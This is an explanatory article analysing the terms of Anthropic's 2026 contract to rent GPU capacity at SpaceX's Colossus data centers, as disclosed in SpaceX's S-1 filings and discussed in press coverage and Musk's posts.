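# The terms of Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's Colossus data centers, as disclosed in SpaceX's S-1

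## Who made the deal, and what is an S-1?

In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, at data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Neither company gave a price at the time. Later in May, SpaceX disclosed the price of $1.25 billion a month because it was about to sell shares to the public and US law required it to describe its business to investors first. It did so in an S-1, a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

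### The companies and the data centers

SpaceX, founded in 2002, earns most of its revenue from rocket launches and from Starlink, its satellite internet service. It came to own AI data centers by buying xAI, another of Musk's companies. Musk started xAI in 2023, and it develops Grok, a family of AI models that competes with Claude. In March 2025, xAI bought the company that owns X, the social network. xAI's merger into SpaceX took effect on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised S-1 of June 1. The merger created a $1.25 trillion company, according to The Star's *Musk reorganises xAI after SpaceX merger* (2026), and by mid-February only half of xAI's twelve co-founders remained. By May, the AI business was called SpaceXAI.

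In 2025, SpaceX devoted $12.7 billion of its $20.7 billion in capital spending to AI. Its AI segment had $3.2 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, which suits it to AI. The GPUs in this deal come from Nvidia. Operators give the size of a data center in megawatts, or millions of watts, because electrical power limits how many chips they can run. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge quantities of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

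The older of the two facilities is on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis. SpaceX calls it Colossus in its filing, while Anthropic and most of the press call it Colossus 1. xAI built it inside the shell of an existing factory and had the first cluster of chips running in 122 days. Colossus II, or Colossus 2 in the press, is a group of data centers in Memphis and just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The research firm SemiAnalysis dates its start to March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis. SpaceX puts the combined computing power of the two facilities at about 1.0 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

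### The announcement of May 6

The deal became public on May 6, 2026, at Anthropic's developer conference in San Francisco. Ami Vora, the company's head of product, said there that Anthropic would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's written announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, put the new capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within the month. That is a little under 1.4 kilowatts per chip and, if both companies count power the same way, roughly 30% of what SpaceX had in the two facilities combined.

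Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX gave a price or an end date. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), published the same day, gives the same GPU count as Anthropic's announcement and lists chip types. Much of the rest is about data centers in orbit, in which Anthropic had "expressed interest" without committing to anything. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that evening that the companies had not disclosed terms.

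Both announcements also left out Colossus II. The programmer Simon Willison first wrote that xAI was keeping the larger site for its own work, but added a correction on June 11 saying that Anthropic had booked capacity there too. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a total of roughly 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites, about 105,000 more than the companies had announced. Neither announcement makes clear whether Anthropic had already agreed by May 6 to take the extra chips.

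### Why SpaceX had capacity to rent out

It is odd for an AI developer to lease a whole data center to a direct competitor. *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, a MarketWatch report by Ji, includes a comment from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, and Musk's explanation of the deal. Mollick thought the deal made it harder to believe that Grok would stay a "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable. Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year, but he now wrote on X that he had spent time with the company's team and been reassured. He said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2".

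By Musk's account, then, SpaceX no longer needed the older site for training. He was not a neutral source, with a share sale a month away, and his explanation is incomplete, because a developer that has moved its training elsewhere can still use the old chips for inference if it has enough users. Grok apparently did not have enough. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train Grok, and that Grok had not used all of its capacity. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, told her he estimated Grok's revenue at under $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion.

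xAI also appears to have been getting little work out of the chips it did use. In April Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had just become president of xAI, told staff in a memo that the training performance of the company's computing was "embarrassingly low" and that he meant to raise it within two months. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* first reported the memo. The Information then reported, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo, that xAI's "model FLOPs utilization" had recently been around 11% across about 500,000 GPUs.

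Model FLOPs utilization compares the arithmetic that chips do for a model each second with the most they could do in theory. A chip can be switched on all day and still have low utilization because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a figure of 11% doesn't mean that 89% of the chips stood idle. Nobody gets near 100%. A researcher at a rival firm told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to pass 40%, but that 11% was still appallingly low.

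A developer that gets little out of each chip needs more chips for the same job, so low utilization does not by itself leave it with any to spare. But it does affect who values the chips most. If all 500,000 GPUs were alike, xAI could have done the same work with about 137,500 of them at 40% utilization. A tenant able to run the hardware at close to that rate could therefore afford to pay much more for it than it was worth to xAI at the time.

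Bloomberg published a more specific account on June 12, *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026). According to unnamed people it cites, SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data center campuses working as one. SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to the other two campuses, which are more than ten miles away. In a large training run, each chip works on its own share of the data, and then the chips must exchange results before any of them can take the next step. Delay on the links between buildings (latency) therefore holds up every chip, and the aging network at Colossus 1 made the delay worse. Colossus 1 also mixes generations of Nvidia chips, so the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. SpaceX had built the newer sites more uniformly around one generation, called Blackwell.

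SpaceX did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. Its own announcement supports the claim about the chips, since SpaceXAI listed H100 and H200 GPUs, from the older Hopper generation, alongside newer GB200s. The claim about the network is harder to reconcile with what SpaceX told investors in its June 1 filing. There it described itself as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", where "coherent" means that the chips work together as one machine. Colossus 1 and Colossus II add up to only about one gigawatt, so a single cluster of that size would seem to need both, and the attempt to join them had reportedly gone wrong. SpaceX may be using "gigawatt-scale" to include facilities designed for that much power, whether or not they have reached it.

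Some coverage went further than Bloomberg's reporting supports. Constantin (2026) wrote in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX rented out the site because it could not make it work for its own models, not because it had a surplus. Ludlow describes a facility that SpaceX was not fully using and judged more valuable to rent out than to have its engineers keep working on.

On that reading, Bloomberg's account and Musk's are compatible. SpaceX had moved its training to Colossus II, and the bad links may well be part of the reason. They would matter much less to Anthropic, which said that the new capacity would serve subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. A model can usually answer a user's question on a small group of chips in one building, so inference does not depend on fast connections to a campus ten miles away.

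All of this concerns Colossus 1, but about a third of the GPUs Anthropic rented were apparently elsewhere. Neither Musk's post nor the network trouble explains why SpaceX would also rent out part of Colossus II, the newer site where it was training its own models. Weak demand for Grok and low utilization seem the likelier reasons there, but SpaceX has not confirmed either.

### What an S-1 is

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must register them with the SEC under the Securities Act of 1933, usually by filing Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, where the company describes its business, finances and risks to investors.

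The law requires a company to describe only those contracts that are "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important in deciding whether to buy. Because the seller of the shares knows more about the business than the buyer, the law puts the burden of disclosure on the seller. Investors can sue if a registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed to include. Anthropic's contract was clearly material. At $1.25 billion a month, it would bring in $15 billion over a full year, compared with SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion from all its businesses.

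An S-1 normally goes through several versions. SpaceX filed the first one confidentially on April 1, Roytburg reported. SEC rules allow this so that the agency's staff can review a draft in private, but the company must publish the document at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. SpaceX and Anthropic made their agreement after the April filing, so SpaceX must have added the contract to a later version.

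Once the S-1 is public, the company revises it by filing amendments, either because the SEC's staff have raised questions or because something has changed. An amendment is often a complete new version of the prospectus, so anyone can compare two versions and see which sentences the company rewrote. SpaceX filed Amendment No. 1 on June 1, 2026. The prospectus in it was still preliminary. The number of shares and their price are blank on the cover, where SpaceX warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The company could not sell any shares until the SEC declared the registration effective. The final prospectus, with the price filled in, followed later in June.

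The SEC's clearance does not mean that the agency approved the shares or judged the prospectus to be accurate. The cover carries a notice to that effect, which adds that claiming otherwise is a crime. Investors therefore had only SpaceX's own description of its contract with Anthropic to rely on. That is still better evidence than a post on X or an anonymous source, because SpaceX can be sued if the description is materially wrong.

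According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus II, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. Either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

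## What did SpaceX's filing say about the contract?

SpaceX made its S-1 public on May 20, 2026, two weeks after the companies announced the deal. The filing runs to about 300 printed pages and describes the Anthropic contract in one paragraph near the front, under the heading "Compute Services Agreements with Third Parties". SpaceX repeated the main sentence on page 146 and put a shorter account in the notes to its financial statements, according to *How long is Anthropic’s lease with SpaceX?* (2026), a TechCrunch article. SpaceX did not file the contract itself, so these passages, and the changes it later made to them, are the main evidence for the original terms.

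### The terms one by one

The customer is Anthropic PBC, a public benefit corporation, which means its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to making a profit. The filing does not make clear which company signed as the supplier. SpaceX writes "we" in the paragraph near the front and "the Company" in the accounts. It defines "the Company" as Space Exploration Technologies Corp. together with its wholly owned subsidiaries, so the signer could be the rocket company or one of the xAI companies it took over in February. TechCrunch wrote that xAI had signed. The difference could affect whom Anthropic could sue if SpaceX failed to deliver.

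SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements". In such an agreement, the customer pays for computing capacity that the supplier owns and runs. Musk and much of the press call the deal a lease, which is accurate enough for most purposes, but Anthropic did not take over a building or a set of chips.

In its May 20 filing, SpaceX described the capacity as "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II". On May 6, both companies had mentioned only Colossus 1. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, also announced on X that Anthropic would add GB200 chips at Colossus 2 throughout June, so the second site was not a complete surprise. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), published on the evening of the filing, called the contract "an expanded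 deal".

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under the contract. SpaceX describes this as a flat sum and does not mention any link to how heavily Anthropic uses the chips. The monthly payment is the best-supported term because an Anthropic spokesperson also confirmed the figure to Business Insider.

Payments run "through May 2029", but SpaceX doesn't give an exact end date. If the last payment covers all of that month, Anthropic would pay the full fee 35 times, from July 2026 to May 2029. If the contract ends on its third anniversary, early in the month, the last payment might be smaller.

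In May and June 2026 SpaceX was still handing over capacity, and Anthropic paid a reduced fee. SpaceX did not disclose how much.

Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and the May 20 S-1 lists no conditions for doing so. The price quoted to 2029 therefore holds only if neither party ends the agreements sooner.

Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, its AI models and the related data. This matters because Anthropic runs Claude on machines that belong to a competitor. SpaceX's other big computing customer at the time, Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI, signed a contract in April with very different terms. SpaceX supplies Cursor with GPUs, the two companies work together on improving Grok, and SpaceX expects to use data from Cursor to train its models. SpaceX describes no such exchange with Anthropic. However, owning the models and data does not by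 itself keep them secret, and SpaceX did not explain what prevents its own staff from seeing Anthropic's models or its users' data.

Finally, SpaceX wrote that "this structure" lets it earn money from the capacity while still being able to move it to "our own internal initiatives if needed". This may be a separate right, or it may only describe the notice clause, which lets SpaceX take the capacity back 90 days after giving notice. SpaceX did not describe a faster way to do so. In the next sentence, it assured investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and Anthropic.

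### How the wording changed

SpaceX revised the paragraph in Amendment No. 1, which it filed on June 1. Amendment No. 2, filed two days later and published as SpaceX's *S-1/A*, has the same wording for the contract.

| Term | S-1 (May 20) | Amendment No. 1 (June 1) and Amendment No. 2 (June 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Colossus and Colossus II | Same |
| Amount of capacity | No figure | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, with processors, storage and networking |
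| Fee | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | Same |
| Reduced fee | May and June 2026, amount not given | Same |
| Notice | 90 days, by either party | 90 days, by either party, after an initial three-month period |
| What SpaceX rents out | "unused compute capacity" | "a portion of the compute capacity" |
| Models and data | Anthropic keeps ownership | Same |
| SpaceX's own needs | SpaceX can reallocate the capacity | Same |

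The GPU count in the filing was new. The companies had already announced more than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, so the other 105,000 or so should be at Colossus II, though both published figures are rounded. SpaceX also said the GPUs came with "exabyte-scale storage" (an exabyte is a million terabytes) and fast networking, but did not say how much of either.

The initial three-month period was also new. In the last week of May, Musk had written on X that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". TechCrunch replied that this contradicted the S-1, in which SpaceX had presented the deal as running for three years. The amendment followed on Monday, June 1. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (2026) compares the old and new versions of the notice clause and calls the addition a "material detail". The timing suggests, but does not establish, that SpaceX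 was responding to the confusion. SpaceX also did not specify when the three months begin. They could run from the signing of the contract, from the day SpaceX handed over the chips, or from July 1, when the full fee started. The earliest and latest of those dates are about two months apart.

SpaceX replaced "unused" with "a portion of", which commits it to less because the new phrase is accurate whether or not the chips would otherwise have been idle. "Unused" implies that they would have been. That implication fit poorly with the rest of the prospectus, in which SpaceX told investors that its computing power was a competitive advantage and that it would spend part of the money from the share sale on more of it. It also fit poorly with the reallocation sentence, since a company that may soon need its chips back does not have much surplus.

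The filing is also consistent with Anthropic renting a very large portion of SpaceX's GPUs. If xAI had about 500,000 GPUs in the spring, as The Information reported, and SpaceX had not added many since, Anthropic was renting about 65% of them.

SpaceX filed the final prospectus on June 12, after selling the shares at $135 each, according to Orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). The table can be checked against that version for the exact terms as of that day. On June 5, SpaceX had disclosed a contract with another large customer, Google, which would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, as Reuters reported in *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026).

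### One agreement or several?

Near the front of the S-1, SpaceX writes of "agreements" in the plural. In the notes to the accounts it describes only one.

Accounting rules require a company to disclose important events that happen between the end of the period its accounts cover and the date it issues them. SpaceX's S-1 includes two sets of accounts, one for the years up to 2025 and one for the first quarter of 2026. Each ends with a note on such events, and both notes contain the same few sentences about Anthropic. TechCrunch found these sentences on pages F-62 and F-96 of the May filing, and they are on pages F-63 and F-97 of Amendment No. 1.

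According to the notes, SpaceX entered into "a cloud services agreement" with Anthropic on May 3, three days before the announcement. Anthropic would pay a monthly fee through May 2029, reduced in May 2026 only. Either party could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX did not state the amount of the fee or name a data center.

The notes and the main text probably differ because of timing. SpaceX checked for later events only up to May 7, when the accounts were ready to issue, so a second agreement signed between May 8 and May 20 would appear in the main text but not in the notes. The other evidence fits this well. On May 6 the companies announced only Colossus 1 and said its capacity would be available within the month. Brown said the GB200 chips at Colossus 2 would follow in June. The May 3 agreement would then cover Colossus 1, and a later one would cover the chips at Colossus 2.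 SpaceX has not confirmed this, and the notes do not mention a second agreement.

Two agreements would also explain the different ramp months. If the fee for Colossus 1 reached its full level in June and the fee for Colossus II did so in July, Anthropic would have paid the full fee for Colossus 1 in June but less than $1.25 billion in total. SpaceX could then correctly write that the first agreement had a reduced fee in May, and that the two together had one in May and June.

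The $1.25 billion would then be the sum of two monthly fees. In the paragraph near the front, SpaceX gives one amount for "these agreements" together, without dividing it between them. If SpaceX charged the same for every GPU, the monthly fees would be about $846 million for Colossus 1 and $404 million for Colossus II. The real fee for Colossus II is probably higher, because its chips are newer on the whole and newer chips usually rent for more.

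The plural "agreements" has other possible explanations. The companies may have signed a general contract with separate orders under it, or the second agreement may have replaced the fee in the first with a new one for both sites, in which case the two fees would not be added together. The plural also doesn't have to mean exactly two agreements.

SpaceX added the initial three-month period to the main text on June 1 but not to the notes, so Amendment No. 1 describes the notice clause both with and without it. The period may have been in the contract from the start, in which case SpaceX left it out of both the main text and the notes in May. Or the companies may have agreed on it later, when they added Colossus II or after the S-1 came out, in which case the notes are correct for May 7. The first explanation seems more likely, because SpaceX presented the period as a feature of the existing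 agreements and mentioned no change to them, but the wording does not rule out the second.

### What SpaceX left out

Even with the additions of June 1, an outsider could not have reconstructed the contract. SpaceX did not disclose:

- the reduced fee for May and June, or how it was calculated;
- the mix of chips. SpaceXAI had named the types at Colossus 1 but not how many there were of each. A GB200 does much more work than an H100, so the same 325,000 chips could amount to very different quantities of computing;
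- service guarantees, such as how much of the time the chips have to be running, how quickly SpaceX must repair them, and whether Anthropic gets money back when they fail;
- penalties, whether for late delivery or for leaving early;
- renewal terms, including whether Anthropic has any right to stay on after May 2029 and at what price.

The S-1 includes no fee for ending the Anthropic contract early, so SpaceX probably would not owe a large one if it left. SpaceX told investors that it might have to pay a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion deferred services fee if it walked away from its option to buy Cursor, and it would presumably also have disclosed a fee on that scale owed to Anthropic. The argument is weaker for a fee that Anthropic would owe, since SpaceX would receive that money, but SpaceX was trying to sell shares and had good reason to mention it.

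SpaceX disclosed a September 30 deadline for providing the agreed number of GPUs to Google, followed by a one-month grace period, Reuters reported. It disclosed no delivery deadline for Anthropic. The Anthropic contract may not have had one, or SpaceX may not have thought it worth mentioning. Colossus 1 was already running, and Anthropic expected to have it within weeks, whereas Google's full payments were still months away.

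Musk also claimed a right that does not appear in SpaceX's description of the contract. Around the time of the announcement, he wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) called this a "kill-switch clause" and noted that it was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and considered this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

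The paragraph on the contract does not mention the right Musk described, in the S-1 or in either amendment, and neither do the notes to the accounts. This omission is evidence against a special clause, because investors would want to know that SpaceX could cut off a customer worth $15 billion a year on grounds as vague as harm to humanity. Musk may have been describing an ordinary term in grand language, since cloud suppliers commonly reserve the right to suspend customers who use their machines for illegal or harmful purposes.

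SpaceX would have little need for a special right to reclaim the chips over harm to humanity. After the initial period, it can end the contract for any reason with 90 days' notice, so such a right would help only if it wanted to act sooner than that.

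## How long were the companies bound, and how much money did that secure?

News reports in May valued the contract at $40 billion to $45 billion. Anthropic had firmly committed to only a small part of that, because either company could end the contract on 90 days' notice. The size of that commitment depends on when a company could first give notice, which SpaceX and Musk described in three different ways between May 20 and June 1.

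### The value if the contract ran to May 2029

The 35 full payments from July 2026 through May 2029 come to $43.75 billion. The reduced fees for May and June 2026 add between nothing and $2.5 billion, so the full-term value is between $43.75 billion and $46.25 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a newsletter that checks companies' securities filings against one another, gives the same range in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

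Later figures allow an estimate of the missing fees. In its quarterly report for April to June, SpaceX attributed 19.5% of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified in October as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's revenue for the quarter was about $7.8 billion, so Customer B brought in about $1.5 billion. The contract dates from May 3, so nearly all of that should be for the two ramp months. The estimate is consistent with SiliconANGLE (2026), which reports that all the cloud services agreements SpaceX signed that quarter produced $1.6 billion in revenue.

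On this estimate, Anthropic paid about 60% of the full fee on average in May and June, and the contract would be worth about $45.3 billion over its full term. The estimate could be off because the revenue a company records in a quarter can differ from what it bills. It also assumes Bloomberg is right about Customer B.

The press used three figures for the total:

- **"More than $40 billion"** comes from Business Insider's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Only Has 180-Day Agreement With Anthropic*. It holds on any assumption. Even if the ramp months had been free and the contract had ended at the start of May 2029, Anthropic would have paid $42.5 billion.
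- **"Nearly $45 billion"** was Bloomberg's figure on the day of the filing, for "the next three years". Bloomberg did not show its arithmetic. Three years at the full fee come to $45 billion, and "nearly" presumably allows for the reduced fee.
- **"$45bn"** appears in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, which multiplies $1.25 billion by 36. May 2026 through May 2029 is really 37 calendar months, two of them at a reduced fee, so this method treats the two ramp months as one full month. That turns out to be close.

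So the press had the total about right. But Anthropic would pay it only if neither company used the notice clause for three years.

### The least that Anthropic had to pay

The binding minimum is what Anthropic would pay if either company gave notice on the first day it could. It also measures how much computing Anthropic could count on, since SpaceX had to keep supplying the chips until the notice ran out. The calculation assumes that leaving early cost nothing extra. The S-1 mentions no exit fee. Stronger evidence comes from SpaceX's statement to the SEC on June 1 that either party could use the exit "without adverse contractual consequences", according to Cape Fear Advisors.

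Counting starts on May 3, 2026, the signing date in the notes to SpaceX's accounts.

In the S-1 of May 20, SpaceX described the 90 days' notice but mentioned no initial period. Under those terms, either company could have given notice on the day of signing and left the contract on August 1. Anthropic would have paid the reduced fees for May and June and the full fee for July.

Under Amendment No. 1, the companies first had to wait three months, until August 3, and 90 days from then is November 1. By then Anthropic would have paid four full monthly fees, for July through October, totaling $5 billion, plus the ramp fees.

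Musk called the deal a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period "thereafter". Taken literally, this means neither company could give notice until October 30, so the contract would last at least 270 days, until January 28, 2027. By then, Anthropic would have paid six full monthly fees for 2026 and most of a seventh for January, about $8.6 billion in total, plus the ramp fees.

| Description of the exit | First day for notice | Earliest end | Full fees until then | With about $1.5 billion for the ramp months |
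|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-1, May 20 | May 3, 2026 | August 1, 2026 | $1.25 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Amendment No. 1, June 1 | August 3, 2026 | November 1, 2026 | $5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Musk's posts, read literally | October 30, 2026 | January 28, 2027 | $8.6 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Nobody gives notice | None | May 31, 2029 | $43.75 billion | $45.3 billion |

Amendment No. 1 is the most reliable of the three, because SpaceX was liable for its accuracy and wrote it after the confusion over the earlier versions. Going by that amendment, Anthropic had committed to about a seventh of the full-term value.

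The dates in the table could be somewhat late or early. If the companies signed a separate agreement for Colossus II later in May, its three months started up to two and a half weeks after those of the first agreement. A larger uncertainty is whether the three months ran from signing or from July 1. If they ran from July 1, neither company could have left before December 30, and the full fees until then would come to about $7.5 billion. SpaceX's later wording suggests the earlier start. Its second-quarter report described its cloud contracts as having an initial period "inclusive of capacity ramp", Cape Fear Advisors notes. That wording covers SpaceX's cloud contracts in general, but the Anthropic contract was by far the largest one then producing revenue.

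Amendment No. 1 could also mean that a company may give notice during the initial period, as long as the contract doesn't end before the period is over. But under that reading, the initial period would be almost pointless if it began at signing. The initial period is three months and the notice period is 90 days, so the initial period would have delayed the earliest exit by only two days.

Published estimates of the firm commitment differ from these figures. In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series on the SpaceX offering, Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's maximum commitment at about $3.8 billion, or three months at the full fee, but acknowledged that the reduced fees would lower it. Although published on July 22, the estimate still counted the 90 days from signing, as in the May 20 version, so it left out the three months that SpaceX had added on June 1. The Next Web's figure of $7.5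 billion for a six-month deal assumes the full fee throughout. It doesn't account for the discount in May and June or the notice period that Musk said would follow the 180 days.

After the initial period, the contract secured much less than most of these sums. On any given day, Anthropic was committed to only the next 90 days' fees, about $3.75 billion, and SpaceX to only 90 days of capacity. If the June 1 terms had stayed in force and neither company had given notice by February 1, 2027, Anthropic would have paid seven full monthly fees, or $8.75 billion, and been committed to another $3.75 billion. The remaining $31.25 billion would still have depended on both companies choosing to continue. The secured amount would have stayed at about $3.75 billion until fewer than 90 days of the contract remained, and then shrunk.

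SpaceX's own accounts suggest that it did not treat the full-term value as secured either. In August it reported $14.1 billion in contracted sales from all the cloud services agreements it had signed in the second quarter, including those with Anthropic and Google, according to SiliconANGLE. In an earlier part of its series, Cape Fear Advisors put the combined headline value of those two contracts at nearly $75 billion. So SpaceX was apparently counting only the sales its customers could not cancel, or something close to it.

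The $14.1 billion doesn't settle which description of the Anthropic exit was correct. Google could not give notice until after December 31, 2026, so Cape Fear Advisors estimated its firm commitment at about $5.5 billion. That leaves $8.6 billion for everything else, which matches the full fees on the literal reading of Musk's posts, but only if SpaceX left out the revenue it had already received and the $14.1 billion contained nothing from Cursor or any other customer. If SpaceX included the revenue already received, the total is consistent with the terms in Amendment No. 1 and leaves about $2 billion for other contracts.

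### Musk's "180 day lease"

Musk's first posts about the length of the deal came a week after the S-1. Some outlets date them to May 27 and others to May 28, probably because he posted around midnight in some American time zones. He was replying to an X user who had suggested that the agreement was for three years, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center*.

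Musk answered that SpaceX had not committed to a multi-year deal, though this one might last years. "This is a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter," he wrote. He said the short term was SpaceX's request, "not Anthropic’s". He added that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but that he had told the company SpaceX might need the computing power back if it became scarce.

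The same day, Rajan reported for Reuters that the S-1 contained the 90-day notice but no mention of a six-month lease. Neither company answered a request for comment that Reuters sent outside business hours.

TechCrunch was much harsher in *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX?*, arguing that Musk's statement "directly contradicts" the S-1, where SpaceX says four times that Anthropic has agreed to pay through May 2029. TechCrunch considered whether Anthropic had promised to pay for three years without SpaceX promising to supply for three years, but rejected this explanation because a one-way commitment makes no sense in a contract that either party can end on three months' notice. It concluded that the mismatch looked like a material misrepresentation to investors, but acknowledged not having seen the contract.

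Business Insider disagreed, saying Musk's post did not contradict the S-1 but did "sharpen the caveat around it". Anthropic may have agreed to pay through May 2029, but SpaceX was saying it had not agreed to rent out the chips for that long.

Business Insider was right that the S-1 never promised three years of revenue. SpaceX disclosed in the same paragraph that the contract ran to 2029 and that it could be ended on 90 days' notice. But Business Insider explained this as a one-way commitment, which TechCrunch had already rejected. TechCrunch's argument was stronger, because either company could give notice, so Anthropic was no more bound to 2029 than SpaceX was.

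The S-1 and Musk's posts still conflicted, which both articles mostly passed over. Under the S-1's wording, either company could have left within 90 days, while Musk said neither could leave for at least 180. His posts therefore described a firmer contract than the S-1 did, with several billion dollars more in guaranteed revenue. Headlines about Musk walking back the deal or preparing to evict Anthropic gave the opposite impression because they compared his 180 days with the three years that many people had assumed.

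This also weakens TechCrunch's charge of misrepresentation. If SpaceX left an initial period out of the S-1, it made its revenue look less secure than it was, which would tend to discourage investors from buying shares. Investors who took "through May 2029" for a guarantee could have thought the revenue more secure than it was, but the S-1 also disclosed the 90-day notice.

The posts were also a problem because the chief executive had just told investors something potentially material that was missing from the prospectus. Feedbagel's *Elon Musk's social media comments on SpaceX-Anthropic deal raise transparency concerns*, a summary of a CNBC report, describes skeptics' worries about transparency and governance. Renée Jones, a law professor and former director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, told The Information that companies are usually very careful at this stage because strict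 rules govern what they may tell the public before and during a share sale.

Musk posted about the contract again on June 1, the day SpaceX added the initial period to its filing. "This is a short-term deal," he wrote, according to Stocktwits. He said the deal might end, or the companies might renew it at a higher, lower or unchanged price. He repeated that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computing power back.

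Musk's talk of renewal does not fit the filing well. Under the terms SpaceX disclosed, the contract continued at $1.25 billion a month until one side ended it, so there was nothing to renew before May 2029. He may have meant that the exit gave each side a chance to renegotiate. Because either company could leave on 90 days' notice, SpaceX could ask for a higher fee, or Anthropic for a lower one, and give notice if the other refused. If so, neither the monthly fee nor the end date was secure.

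### Do three months and 90 days make 180 days?

The terms in Amendment No. 1 nearly match Musk's 180 days. May 3 to August 3 is 92 days, and the notice period adds 90, so the contract had to last at least 182 days. Someone writing a short post could easily call that a 180-day lease.

A remark by SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, offers some support for this. On SpaceX's August earnings call, he told investors that the company had signed up another $6.7 billion of cloud revenue "over a six-month period", according to Constellation Research's *SpaceX’s Q2 takeaways*. SpaceX's executives may have usually counted both the initial period and the notice period when they described a contract's length. But Johnsen may equally have meant a contract with a fixed term of six months.

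If the 180 days already include the notice, the word "thereafter" makes no sense, because it means the notice comes after them. There are at least three possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that Musk spoke loosely. If neither company gave notice in August, the contract would still be running after 180 days, and either company could then end it on 90 days' notice. His sentence is true in that case and leaves out only that either company could have given notice earlier.

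He may also have counted the notice period twice, by taking 180 days as the minimum length of the deal and then adding the notice period to it.

The least likely explanation is that the contract did have an initial period of 180 days and SpaceX's amended filing was wrong. SpaceX rewrote the sentence four days after a public argument about this point, and its lawyers could check the new wording against the contract. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX also kept "three-month" in the final prospectus of June 12.

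Three months plus 90 days therefore probably reconciles Musk's number with the filing, but not everything in his sentence. The difference between leaving on November 1 and leaving on January 28 is about $3.6 billion at the full fee. The May 20 version can't be reconciled with either account, because it gives a minimum of 90 days, which can't be counted as 180.

Cape Fear Advisors wrote in July that neither company had filed a clarification and that the discrepancy between the S-1 and Musk's posts remained unresolved. But the June 1 amendment was in effect a clarification, though SpaceX did not label it as one or mention the posts.

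### What the exit gave SpaceX

Musk said the term was short because SpaceX might need the chips itself, which fits the sentence about reallocation in the filing. SpaceX also reported in the filing that it was training Grok 5, its next model, at Colossus II. If that model succeeded, SpaceX would need many more chips to answer users.

The reason is more convincing for some of the chips than for others. Colossus 1 reportedly had network trouble, so SpaceX had little to gain from taking it back for a large training run, though it could still have used the chips for inference. The GPUs at Colossus II would have been more useful for training. If the two sites had separate agreements, SpaceX might have been able to end the one for Colossus II and keep collecting rent for Colossus 1.

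SpaceX could also profit from the exit without using the chips itself, because a supplier with a short contract can replace its tenant or charge it more when the market price is rising. SpaceX told the SEC in a letter that if the Anthropic agreements ended, it could "easily" move the capacity to other customers because there was a shortage, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The letter called this flexibility "a reason why the Company negotiated for a termination provision". The week before his posts about the lease, Musk had written that SpaceX was talking to other companies about renting them computing power on a large scale, Rajan reported.

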